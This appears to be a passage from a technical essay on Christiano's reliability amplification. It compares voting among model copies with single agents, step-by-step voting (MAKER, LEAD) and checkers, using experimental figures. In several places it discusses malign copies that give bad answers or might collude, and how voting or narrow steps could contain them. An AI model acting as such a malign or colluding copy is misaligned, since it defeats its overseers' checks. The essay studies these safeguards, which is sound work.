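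If the total budget is fixed, the copies must share it. When n copies use a fraction a of the budget to argue, each has (1 − a)/n of it left for the task. Three copies that use half the budget to argue have one sixth each. A single system with a day to compare two tram designs can make 86,400 one-second calls in sequence, while each of the three copies can make only 14,400, which takes four hours. Distillation does not undo this loss, because the new model learns to imitate answers that took four hours of work instead of a day.

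Nested votes quickly shrink each copy's share of the budget. If every level of voting uses half its budget for argument, two levels leave each of nine copies with 40 minutes of a 24-hour day. Five levels, which ten-call rounds need when δ is 20%, leave each of 243 copies with 11 seconds.

Christiano listed "less time to think" as one of three differences between his scheme and ordinary redundant computation. Redundancy normally multiplies the computation needed by a constant, but his copies also have to argue about actions and criticise one another's choices, so each has less time for its own choices. He wrote that it was unclear whether anything could offset this. His limit is somewhat looser than a fixed budget, since it allows any number of copies within a day. Three copies running in parallel would lose only the half day they spend arguing.

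The capability a copy loses when its share of the budget shrinks depends on how steeply its results improve with computing time. If more time stops helping after an hour, cutting the copy's share from a day to four hours doesn't reduce its capability.

### When a divided budget beats a single agent

Liu and colleagues prove when a deep tree of voters amplifies a small lead over chance. They also compare such a tree with a single agent on the same budget. The single agent's lead grows as x^β, where x is its compute and β describes how much it gains from more compute. At β = 0.3, for example, doubling the compute raises the lead by 23%. The tree's lead grows as n^s, where n is the number of voters and s depends on group size, error correlation and message quality.

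If n voters split a budget B equally and messages cost nothing, each voter's lead is proportional to (B/n)^β, and voting multiplies it by n^s. The result is proportional to

B^β × n^(s − β).

Splitting the budget is therefore better only if s is greater than β. In groups of three with independent errors and perfect messages, each level of voting multiplies the lead by 1.5 and needs three times as many voters, so s = log 1.5 / log 3, or about 0.37. It rises slightly with group size, to 0.39 for groups of five and 0.40 for groups of seven, but Liu and colleagues prove that no group size can bring it above 0.5. If an agent's lead grows with the square root of its compute or faster, splitting the budget across a tree of majority votes therefore cannot beat spending it all on one agent.

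Correlated errors and misread messages both lower s, as the formula shows for groups of three.

| Error correlation, ρ | s with perfect messages | s with 1% of messages misread | s with 5% misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.07 | below 0, the lead shrinks |

At the correlation of 0.42 reported in *The Six Sigma Agent*, s is 0.23 with perfect messages, so splitting would be worthwhile only if the model gained fairly little from more compute. Liu and colleagues say β has to be measured for each model and task.

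Messages also use up part of the budget, so a vote can be worthwhile with a large budget but not with a small one. Suppose each of three copies sends a 200-token message (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write) and a final call reads it, adding 400 tokens per copy. By the same reasoning, at β = 0.2 the three copies beat a single agent only if the total budget exceeds about 2,000 tokens. At β = 0.3 the break-even budget is about 5,400 tokens, and an error correlation of 0.2 raises it to about 53,000.

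If Christiano's copies use half the budget to argue, each member of a group of three has a sixth of the budget left. If arguing doesn't make the votes more accurate, the group outperforms a single copy with the whole budget only when 1.5 × (1/6)^β is greater than 1, which requires β to be below 0.23. Repeating a verdict through unreliable messages makes it less reliable, as in von Neumann's one-gate memory, so arguing is worth half the budget only if it adds information, for example when a copy checks a maintenance figure against its source.

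### When failures are already rare

The comparison of s with β holds only for weak signals, when voters are barely better than chance and the tree's accuracy is still far from its plateau. An agent that is right 99% of the time can barely increase its lead. Reliability amplification is meant for such agents, so comparing failure rates is more useful.

Ordinary mistakes may become rarer when a call has longer to work. For example, if halving a call's budget doubles its failure rate, a copy with one sixth of the budget fails six times as often as a single call with all of it. If the single call fails with probability ε and recognition is perfect, the vote then fails with probability about 3(6ε)², or 108ε². Under these assumptions, splitting the budget helps if ε is below about 0.96%. When the single call fails 2% of the time, the vote fails 4.0% of the time, but when the single call fails 0.1%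 of the time, the vote fails only 0.011% of the time.

With smaller shares, recognition failure also has to be rarer. Under the same illustrative assumption, the vote's failure probability is at least 18δε when ε is small, so δ has to be below 1/18 (5.6%) instead of 1/3.

Malign failures are different because, in Christiano's model, the probability that a call is malign does not depend on how long it thinks. Giving the whole budget to a single call may even make a malign error harder to detect. Voting can still reduce the risk, even when each copy gets only a sixth of the budget. Δ is therefore the capability given up for protection that longer thinking in a single call can't provide.

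### Agent teams on matched budgets

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They tried to give single agents and teams the same tools, prompts and total compute.

The table shows three of the four team structures. In the independent team, the agents work alone and a final step joins their outputs. In the debating team, they exchange arguments and try to reach a consensus. In the centralised team, an orchestrator assigns subtasks and checks the results. The percentages for teams are changes relative to the single agent, so −70.0% means success fell from 56.8% to 17.0%.

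| Task | Success of one agent | Independent | Debating | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +74.5% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% | +0.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −5.4% | −3.1% |
| Sequential planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −41.5% | −50.3% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% | −1.2% |

On the sixth benchmark, a set of command-line tasks, a single agent succeeded 34.4% of the time. The independent team did 1.7% better and the centralised team did 19.2% worse. Across all benchmarks and team structures, the average change was −0.3%.

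The large gain in financial analysis came mostly from dividing the work. One agent studied regulation and news, another searched company filings, a third assessed the effects on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. This is closer to capability amplification than to a vote, since the agents were not checking the same answer. The planning tasks could not be divided this way. A single agent made a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the item. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

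The debating team is the closest to Christiano's scheme. It succeeded 47.7% of the time on average, compared with 46.6% for a single agent, but took 26.1 turns instead of 7.2. The "independent" team's heavy losses are weak evidence about voting, because its final step joined the outputs without comparing them or looking for a majority.

#### How equal the budgets were

Kim and colleagues report coordination overheads of 58% for independent teams, 263% for debating teams, 285% for centralised teams and 515% for hybrid teams, which combine an orchestrator with discussion among the agents. These figures match the increase in turns over a single agent. A hybrid team took 44.3 turns, 515% more than the single agent's 7.2. If both used the average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, the single agent had about 670 tokens per turn and the hybrid team about 110. Christiano was worried about splitting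 a budget into such small shares.

The budgets were probably not equal, though. Kim and colleagues also report success per 1,000 tokens, which was five times as high for single agents as for hybrid teams. The two had nearly the same success rate, so the hybrid teams must have used almost five times as many tokens by that measure. On an equal budget, teams would probably have done worse than the table shows.

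#### The 45% threshold

Teams tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, plausibly because a strong agent leaves a team fewer mistakes to correct while the coordination overhead stays the same. This rule matched the results for 15 of the 16 pairs of models and benchmarks in software repair and command-line work. As models improve, single agents will pass the threshold on more tasks.

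The exact value is uncertain. It comes from a regression in which the benefit of adding agents shrinks as the single agent's score rises, and that interaction is not statistically significant once the analysis accounts for correlation between results from the same benchmark. The association between a single agent's score and the scores of all systems remains significant, but it mostly reflects that some tasks are easier than others. The debating team's gain on office tasks, where the single agent's success rate is 62.9%, is also an exception.

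#### Two kinds of error factor

The paper's best-known figures are that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. They come from analysing tokens in execution traces, the step-by-step records of what agents did. The figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures caused, not counts of wrong final answers.

Kim and colleagues define a separate task-level factor, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, and put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. For example, independent teams failed 63.0% of the time on average and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. This ratio could not reach 17.2, because even a team that failed every task would have a ratio of only 1.87. The task-level factor is the relevant one for the failure probabilities in Christiano's model, though neither factor measures how malign failures spread.

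### Votes compared with longer reasoning

The simplest alternative to a vote among several copies is to let one copy reason for longer. Experiments comparing the two seem to contradict each other, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in how long each copy can usefully reason.

One longer chain of reasoning usually beats a vote among copies that have too little time to finish. *L1* (2025) trained models to control the length of their reasoning and found that majority voting was almost always worse than a longer chain of reasoning with the same number of tokens. Voting improved some results by more than 10% when it was given extra tokens beyond that budget. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested Gemma3 12B on tasks with many steps, comparing a majority vote among short answers at each turn with one answer that included written reasoning and used as many tokens. The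 vote did only slightly better than a single short answer and much worse than the reasoned one.

For some problems, no practical number of short attempts is enough. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) prove that one long chain of reasoning can match exponentially many short ones on certain problems about whether points in a network are connected. Intuitively, a chain too short to trace the whole path ends in a guess, so its vote is barely better than chance.

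*The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) compared independent attempts with a series in which each attempt could build on the previous ones, using five open models on mathematics and science questions. With equal token limits, the series did better in 43 of 45 comparisons. In the most extreme case, Qwen3-235B answered 76.7% of a set of competition problems correctly with the series, against 30.0% with voting among six independent attempts. The limit of 4,096 tokens per attempt may explain much of the gap, because a series can continue unfinished work, while independent attempts each start from the beginning and may all reach the limit.

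Voting does better once a single chain stops benefiting from more tokens. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) made models think longer by inserting "Wait" whenever they were about to stop. In one test, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average chain grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, a majority vote among independent chains was up to 22% more accurate than forced thinking. This comparison favours voting, because the model would otherwise have stopped much earlier. *ParaThinker* (2025) found a similar limit on competition mathematics. A single chain gained nothing from a budget above 32,000 tokens, but a model trained to combine several parallel lines of reasoning kept improving.

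#### How the cost shrinks as the budget grows

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, measured the effect of the budget directly. They gave four models questions that require combining several facts, and set limits on total thinking tokens ranging from 100 to 10,000. In the debate, two copies of a model answered the question and criticised each other, and a further call gave the final answer. In the ensemble, several copies answered independently and a judge chose one answer. The table gives average accuracy over the four models and two sets of questions.

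| Total thinking tokens | One agent | Debate | Ensemble with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

The figures for 100 tokens mean little, because the models produced no useful reasoning at that length. From 1,000 tokens upwards, the single agent barely improved, while the groups slowly caught up as each copy's share of the tokens became large enough. This comparison comes about as close to measuring Δ as any of these experiments. Debate lowered accuracy by 3.0 percentage points at 1,000 tokens and by 0.6 points at 10,000. These are net figures and already include any mistakes that the groups corrected.

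The models did not have to use their full token limits. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, a single Gemini-2.5-Flash agent wrote fewer than 300 tokens of visible reasoning on average, and a team whose members worked in sequence wrote about twice as many. The comparison therefore somewhat favors teams.

Even with 10,000 tokens, the groups did not overtake the single agent, probably because both failed on many of the same questions. On the harder set, a single Gemini-2.5-Flash agent and the sequential team failed on the same question 61% of the time. If their failures had been independent, this would have happened 48% of the time.

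Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to prefer a single agent. A message between agents cannot contain more information about the right answer than the full context it summarises, so an agent that uses the full context perfectly does at least as well as one that reads only the message. Liu and colleagues similarly argue that trees of voters are useful only because one agent can read a limited amount of text. But real models do not use their context perfectly, and when Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of its tokens with random ones, the sequential team did better than the single agent. A malign call is a more serious exception, since it can give a bad answer even when it has all the information.

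The small gap at 10,000 tokens is encouraging for malign failures. If a group's good copies can outvote a bad one, the group gains that protection while losing only 0.6 points of accuracy. However, the experiment did not include bad copies, and the debate had only two participants, so neither could outvote the other. Newer models can also reason usefully for longer than the ones tested, so they may need a larger budget before the gap becomes this small.

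#### Independent proposals and shared deadlines

Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, compared up to eight independent solutions to mathematics and programming problems with up to eight produced in sequence, where the model could see its earlier work. The independent solutions gave better results, and they found that this advantage had little to do with the number of tokens. The comparison used equal numbers of solutions but not equal compute, since models that saw earlier solutions thought for a much shorter time.

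Gu and colleagues checked three possible causes of the gap. Applying the same selection method to both kinds of attempt narrowed the gap in some cases but did not close it. Adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code left accuracy at about 62–63%, so longer inputs did not explain the gap either. The most likely cause was that models explored too little. When given their earlier solutions, they tended to repeat them, sometimes word for word. On one problem with the answer 735, a model gave 147 in both its seventh and eighth solutions, with nearly the same reasoning.

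Christiano's copies talk before they propose actions. If they imitate one another's drafts as readily as models repeat their own, it may be better for each copy to write a proposal before any discussion. Otherwise the group uses the compute of three copies but produces little more than one independent attempt.

The balance changes again if time is scarcer than tokens, because copies that run in parallel take only as long as the slowest one. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) had models skip their usual written reasoning and chose among many short answers produced in parallel. This did better than reasoning methods that took a similar amount of time, and also beat a single answer with full reasoning, which took much longer. Under a deadline like Christiano's one-day limit, the number of copies mainly affects the computing bill, and each copy loses only the time it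 spends arguing.

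## Splitting a task into very small steps

When several copies share a budget, a builder can give each one a smaller job instead of less time for the same job. Suppose a call that handles ten lines of a tram budget fails 10% of the time, while a call that handles one line fails 1% of the time. Splitting alone barely helps, because ten one-line calls still have a 9.6% chance of at least one failure. But it allows a vote of three on each line, which lowers that chance to 0.3% if recognition is perfect.

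In November 2025, Meyerson and colleagues introduced MAKER, a system that assigns exactly one step to each model call and holds a vote on every step. It completed more than a million steps without an error. However, the task suited the method unusually well, and the same approach later failed on a puzzle with fewer than 200 steps.

### One move per call

The task is the Towers of Hanoi with twenty disks. Each call receives the rules, the previous move, the current position of every disk and a strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it where it is. The call returns a move and the resulting position, and a program passes both to the next call without any earlier history.

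MAKER chooses each move by sampling replies until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. It discards replies that are longer than 750 tokens or don't follow the required format, because both are signs of confusion. In one overlong reply, the model overlooked that the smallest disk was on disk 2 and treated disk 2 as free to move. It then found three legal moves where there should have been only one, and repeated the same reasoning until it reached the 2,048-token limit. Discarding such a reply wastes little work, because each reply covers only one move.

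### How large the lead has to be

Let p be the chance that one sampled answer is right, and suppose that all wrong samples give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Each sample then raises the right answer's lead by one with probability p and lowers it by one with probability 1 − p. Voting ends when the lead reaches k or −k.

Any sequence of votes that the right answer wins contains k more right votes than wrong ones. Reversing every vote in it gives a sequence that the wrong answer wins, and this sequence is ((1 − p)/p)^k times as likely. Every winning sequence has exactly one such mirror image, so the same factor gives the odds of a wrong decision against a right one. The step is therefore right with probability

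1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

At p = 0.9 and k = 3, the vote goes wrong once in 730 times. A task of N independent steps succeeds with this probability raised to the power N. To reach a target success rate t, k has to be at least

ln(t^(−1/N) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p),

rounded up to a whole number. This grows only as the logarithm of N. At p = 0.9, a task ten times as long needs a lead about one vote larger.

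Each sampled vote adds p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, to the lead on average, so reaching a lead of k takes an average of about k/(2p − 1) samples. The table applies both formulas to 1,048,575 steps and a 95% target.

| Chance that one sample is right, p | Lead needed, k | Average samples per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 42 | 210 |
| 0.51 | 421 | about 21,000 |

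Stopping as soon as one answer is far enough ahead saves many samples. At p = 0.9, this takes an average of 10 votes per step, whereas a majority vote of fixed size would need 29 to be as reliable.

With a fixed vote of three and this many steps, a full cycle would need a failure rate below about one in three million per call. If k can grow with the task, any failure rate below one half is low enough in principle, and the table shows the cost of operating near one half. The formula also covers malign copies that agree on the same wrong move, provided that each sample is bad independently and the good copies all find the right move. A program can count identical answers, so recognition failure doesn't arise.

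### Why longer calls cost more

Suppose each call does m steps instead of one. It gets all of them right with probability p^m, and the right answer cannot win the vote until at least k samples have matched it exactly. That takes about k/p^m samples, which grows exponentially with m.

Meyerson and colleagues work this out for a race between the right sequence of moves and one particular sequence with a single error. The odds between these two are the same as for single steps, so k falls only slightly as m grows. But just a share p^(m−1) of samples match either one, and the rest are wasted. If generating one step costs c, the whole task costs about

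cNk / (p^(m−1)(2p − 1)).

The next table uses this formula to compare the total generated text with the total for one step per call, again for a million steps and a 95% target.

| Steps per call, m | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 25,000 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | about 3 × 10⁴⁵ | 17,000 | 1.8 |

The cost stays roughly flat until m approaches 1/(1 − p), the average number of steps between errors, and then rises very quickly. Single steps are not always cheapest. At p = 0.999, having each call do a hundred steps would cost slightly less, because a lead of two votes would be enough. The formula also leaves out the cost of rereading the prompt in every call. On the other hand, it assumes that p is the same in long calls as in short ones, and models often become less accurate as their context fills up.

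### A million moves without an error

Before the main run, Meyerson and colleagues estimated error rates on a random sample of steps and used the formulas to project the cost of the whole task. The table shows five of the ten configurations they tried.

| Model | Error rate per step | Lead needed, k | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.6% | 6 | $1,700 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
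| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 35.7% | 29 | $41,900 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.4% | 12 | $71,200 |

A model with a low price per token can cost more overall. GPT-4.1-nano costs a quarter as much per token as GPT-4.1-mini, but it makes so many mistakes that its projected total cost is twelve times as high. A small Llama model got every sampled step wrong, so no number of votes would have helped.

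They chose GPT-4.1-mini because the service that hosted gpt-oss-20B was less dependable. At an error rate of 0.22%, the formula predicts that a run with k = 3 finishes without an error 98.9% of the time, compared with 0.6% for k = 2. The run made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. A single success cannot confirm the 98.9% figure, but the individual votes provide much more evidence and mostly match the theory. After the first three rounds of voting, the number of undecided steps fell exponentially.

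One exception was step 10,241, which took 18 rounds. If every step had an error rate of 0.22%, voting would almost never take that long, so this step must have been much harder than average. The right move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. In two wrong answers, the model read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end, mistook disk 14 for the top disk, and moved disk 13 onto it. The two answers described the resulting position differently, so they counted as separate candidates. This split the wrong votes and probably helped the right answer win.

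With the 2,048-token limit and a program that repaired badly formatted replies, the first two samples were also both wrong far more often than they would have been if errors were independent. Independence would predict at most one or two of these double errors in the million steps. Discarding such replies helped mainly by removing some of the double errors. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones, but they were too rare to affect the average error rate much.

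An earlier test gave only weak evidence that errors were independent. Two runs on the same 10,000 steps had no errors in common, but at an error rate of 0.22%, we would expect only about 0.05 shared errors if errors were independent. The test could easily have found none even if the expected number were twenty times higher.

### A puzzle on which voting failed

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested the same combination of single steps and voting on a second puzzle, Checkers Jumping. A row of red pieces must swap places with an equally long row of blue ones by sliding and jumping. As with the Towers of Hanoi, the prompt contained a strategy that solves the puzzle. OpenAI's o4-mini solved it 76% of the time with 11 pieces on each side, 16% with 12, and never with 13, although that version takes only 195 moves.

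The two puzzles differ in how errors are spread over the steps. In the Towers of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any step, with up to 12 disks. In Checkers Jumping, most steps had almost no errors, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time. On those steps, voting selects the wrong answer. Each call receives only the current position, so later calls cannot detect the mistake.

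The models usually failed at writing out the pieces and rarely at choosing the move. On its hardest steps, o4-mini had to write out a long run of identical red pieces and left one out, while GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one. Disks in the Towers of Hanoi have different numbers, which makes them easier to copy. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the pieces, though they did not test this. If it works, a small change in notation could help more than extra votes. The hard steps also differed between models, so a vote among different models might get some of them right.

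Their remedy, LEAD, has the model take somewhat larger steps when its answers differ. It samples several answers for the next move and accepts the move if they all match. Otherwise, the model writes out the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one. LEAD drops continuations that contradict the moves already made, then uses the rest to vote on the next move.

| Pieces on each side | Solved with single-step voting | Solved with LEAD | Tokens, voting | Tokens, LEAD |
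|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 76% | 100% | 1.0 million | 3.8 million |
| 12 | 16% | 56% | 1.3 million | 5.6 million |
| 13 | 0% | 76% | 1.5 million | 7.0 million |

The smallest possible step is not always the most reliable one. In a puzzle with 15 pieces a side, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right half the time when it started at that step, and every time when it started two moves earlier.

LEAD still depends on disagreement to detect a hard step. With 17 pieces a side, GPT-5.2's samples often agreed on a wrong answer. Pushkin and Abbé had to draw 70 samples per step to reveal disagreement, and LEAD then used about 21 times as many tokens as single-step voting.

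### What the next call needs to know

In the Towers of Hanoi, each call needs only the position of the disks and the last move. Work on a tram budget is harder to pass from one call to the next. If one call estimates maintenance costs and passes on only the total, the next call has no record that the figure assumes no work on the old bridge.

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, compare this loss with the benefit of starting afresh, using the example of an agent that checks one ledger transaction per step. In their illustrative numbers, a fresh agent fails on about 1% of steps. If an agent keeps everything in its context, its failure rate per step rises to 5% by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the hundredth. Passing a short summary to a new agent loses something essential about 2% of the time.

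With these numbers, using a single agent works better than switching agents after every transaction if the ledger has up to 21 transactions. On a ledger of 100, a single agent succeeds 0.002% of the time, a new agent for every transaction 4.8%, and a new agent for every five transactions 16%. Giving each agent four or five transactions works best, because smaller groups need too many handovers.

They also measured both effects on a real ledger task with one model, and from this predicted that agents doing five steps each would overtake a single agent at about 10 transactions. The five-step agents did win at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, with success rates within 9 percentage points of the predictions. They did not test fewer than 20 transactions, so the predicted crossover point is unconfirmed.

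Errors can also spread when no information is lost between steps. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) describes a five-step tax task in which a wrong product classification can distort the later decisions about jurisdiction, rate, exemptions and who has to pay. Voting on those later steps does little to correct the error, because every voter starts from the same wrong classification.

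MAKER also relied on exact matches between answers. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a model could decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. That would let the method handle more tasks, but the vote itself could again go wrong. If the model spoiled one decision in a million, a run of just over a million steps would fail about 65% of the time.

The prompt also supplied the strategy, so the run tested whether models can carry out a plan, not whether they can make one. In a preliminary experiment on multiplication, models also proposed ways to split the problem and, in separate calls, voted on the proposals. With enough votes, this version solved every test problem with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. But multiplication has well-known methods and a single right answer. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems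 are impossible or impractically expensive to split this finely.

They also see a safety benefit in small steps. A call with one narrow job and little context has less influence over the result, is easier to audit and has fewer opportunities to collude with other calls. This seems plausible for malign failures when each step has a clear right answer. But in an open-ended task, a narrow view could also keep good copies from noticing that a harmless-looking step serves a bad plan.

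### Checking steps instead of voting on them

Voting needs more samples per step as a chain gets longer because nothing tells the system when an answer is right. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much a checker would save. If a perfect checker examines each candidate and the model tries again after every rejection, a chain of N steps costs on average

N(1 + c)/(1 − ε)

calls, where c is the price of a check relative to a call. The cost per step no longer depends on the length of the chain. When samples are right 90% of the time and a check costs as much as a call, each step costs 2.2 calls, compared with 10 for voting on a million-step task.

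An imperfect checker saves much less. Suppose it accepts a wrong candidate with probability a and rejects a right one with probability r, and a candidate has to pass t independent checks. The odds that an accepted answer is wrong are then

(ε/(1 − ε)) × (a/(1 − r))^t.

With ε = 10%, a = 10% and r = 5%, each step's candidate must pass seven checks in a row for a million-step task to reach the 95% target. Even if checking stops at the first rejection, each step takes an average of 1.6 candidates and 8.8 checks. That is about as much compute as voting uses, if a check takes as much compute as a call. The actual amount would probably be higher, because in tests with GPT-6 Astra the checker's error rate depended on the candidate, so repeated checks were not independent.

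#### How often to check

When one check can cover several steps, it may be cheaper to check only occasionally. If a perfect checker examines every j steps and the model redoes all j after a rejection, the average cost per step is

(1 + c/j) / (1 − ε)^j.

Checking more often adds work but reduces how much has to be redone. When ε and the work per check, c, are both small, the best interval between checks is close to √(c/ε).

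Zhao and colleagues tested this on GPT-6 Astra's 16-step arithmetic chains. They correctly predicted that, of the checking intervals they tried, the best would be 4 steps when a check takes 1 call, 8 steps when it takes 4, and 16 steps when it takes 16. In a separate test, checking every four steps produced 99 correct chains out of 100 and used an average of 25.2 calls per chain. Without checks, 51 were correct, using 16 calls per chain. Voting with 15 samples per step solved all six chains they tried it on, but used 240 calls per chain.

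Checking worked so well here partly because a program could combine the arithmetic of several steps into one formula and test the result directly. No such formula exists for a maintenance budget, and a model cannot redo steps that have lasting effects.

#### One call for the whole chain

Capable models can also do many steps in a single call. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 70 chains of 16 mathematics problems, linked so that each problem depended on an earlier answer. The table compares three ways of solving them.

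| Method | Chains with all 16 answers right | Input tokens per chain |
|---|---|---|
| One call for the whole chain | 64 of 70 | 1,311 |
| One call per problem, with the full history | 65 of 70 | 35,124 |
| One call per problem, with only the needed answers, plus a checker | 70 of 70 | 3,217 |

The single call used the least input but was less reliable than the method with a checker. Splitting alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because separate calls given the full history did only slightly better than one call. The rest may come from leaving out irrelevant history, adding a checker or both. The single call's result works out to an error rate of only about 0.6% per problem, so a strong model may not need finer steps until the chain is much longer.

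### When a finished step is safe to keep

A system that checks its steps can keep the results that pass and retry only the ones that fail. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* analyses a procedure that keeps the first accepted result at each step and gives up if R attempts in a row are rejected. Let ρ be the chance that an attempt is rejected and α the chance that an accepted result is wrong. If both have the same values at every step, a chain of N steps succeeds with probability of at least

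((1 − ρ^R)(1 − α))^N.

More attempts make the procedure less likely to give up, but they don't change α. If the model and the checker stay the same, a candidate accepted on the tenth attempt is as likely to be wrong as one accepted on the first. The checker's accuracy is therefore the main constraint on long chains. To guarantee a 95% success rate, α must be below 0.051% for a chain of 100 steps and below 0.0051% for a chain of 1,000.

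The paper gives an example with 100 steps, in which the checker rejects half of all attempts and 0.02% of accepted results are wrong. With up to 12 attempts per step, the guaranteed success rate is just over 95.6%. The system makes fewer than 200 attempts in total on average, out of a maximum of 1,200. If 1% of accepted results were wrong instead, the guaranteed success rate would never exceed 37%, however many attempts the system made.

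The guarantee covers only what the checker examined. If the checker compares only the final figure with a reference, but the system also keeps the reasoning behind that figure, a mistake in the reasoning can still cause errors in later calls. Keeping only the figure avoids this but may leave out an assumption that later steps need.

The paper's experiments do not test this guarantee. In one of them, four DeepSeek models solved the second of two mathematics problems 36.2% of the time without any context from the first, 57.2% with its answer, and 58.3% with its answer and reasoning. But the second problem did not depend on the first, and the prompts also contained different instructions, so the instructions, rather than the reused results, may explain much of the gain.

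Another experiment shows how much the value of retries depends on the task. On three-digit addition in base 7, a small DeepSeek model solved 8% of the problems on the first attempt and 98% at least once in 32 attempts. On base-7 multiplication with seven or more digits, it never found a correct answer, so even a perfect checker would have had no correct answer to accept.

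## Whether reliability and capability can rise together

Each cycle of voting, composing and distilling in iterated amplification should make the next model both more reliable and more capable. Christiano argued that a sufficiently reliable model is almost guaranteed to improve in both respects if voting works as well as possible. He thought the less favourable case was more likely, and he gave a condition for that case too.

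### The argument for very reliable models

The favourable case has four steps.

1. A vote lowers capability by some amount, Δ.
2. Some fixed number of capability steps, k, more than wins this back. Each step combines N calls.
3. Those k steps multiply the failure probability by at most N^k, a number that does not depend on ε.
4. The vote cuts the failure probability faster than linearly, at best from ε to about 3ε². If ε is small enough, this outweighs any fixed multiplier.

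If the vote comes first, the failure probability after one cycle is about 3N^k ε², so the cycle improves reliability when ε is below 1/(3N^k). With ten-call steps, the model's initial failure probability must be below 3.3% if one step makes up for the capability lost in a vote, but below 0.033% if it takes three. A model that starts at 0.01% and needs three steps per vote would reach about 0.003% after one cycle and 0.0003% after two, while gaining capability in each cycle.

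Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove a similar result for a chain of decisions chosen by critics and comparators. The chance that the chain fails is at most the number of decisions times the largest chance of failure at any one of them, even if the decisions influence one another. Extra checks cut the chance of failure at each decision exponentially, so a chain ten times as long needs only three or four more critic calls per proposal to keep the same bound, if each call catches a bad proposal half the time. But the proof also assumes that the model always has some minimum chance of proposing a good action, and a malign copy acting as a critic would break its assumptions about the critics.

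### Whether capability steps can win back the loss

Much depends on step 2, because voting adds no capability of its own and all of the gain has to come from composition. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) proves that voting adds no capability when the votes are repeated checks of one answer. A majority of n independent checks errs with probability at most e^(−n/18), but the set of answers that a reliable checker would accept stays the same.

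Christiano's *Capability amplification* (2016) describes how composition could get stuck. One policy is *reachable* from another if they are connected by a chain in which each policy is no better than the amplified version of the one before. An *obstruction* is a dividing line between policies that amplification can't cross. In one example, a person knows a random function that assigns yes or no to each string of bits, and others can learn the value for a string only by reading it to that person at one bit per second. A procedure that lasts a day can't query strings longer than 86,400 bits, so the system never learns the function's value on longer strings, however often the builder repeats the procedure.

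A vote could push a policy below such a line. Suppose a copy needs six hours to learn enough about old bridges to plan their inspection. A copy with a full day can do this, but one with a sixth of a day has only four hours. Adding more four-hour copies helps only if they can divide the understanding among themselves. Christiano thought this kind of division might be extremely hard. His example was writing a good textbook on general relativity with people who each work for one day and have never encountered calculus.

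The gains from composition may also shrink. Under some simple assumptions, Christiano expected repeated amplification to converge to a fixed point, a policy that further amplification does not improve. Near that point, each composition step adds little capability, while each vote may reduce capability as much as before, so the combined cycle would stall earlier than composition alone.

Treating capability as a single number is also a problem. In *Capability amplification*, one policy counts as better than another only if it is at least as good in every situation. A vote might damage long-term planning while composition improves short factual answers, and these changes would not cancel even if the average score stayed the same.

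Christiano and colleagues were optimistic about composition partly because it only has to help a little. If ten copies of a model together do 10% better than one, the next model can still learn from them. When the cycle also includes voting, a small gain is no longer enough, because voting may reduce capability by more than composition adds.

### The condition when votes help by a constant factor

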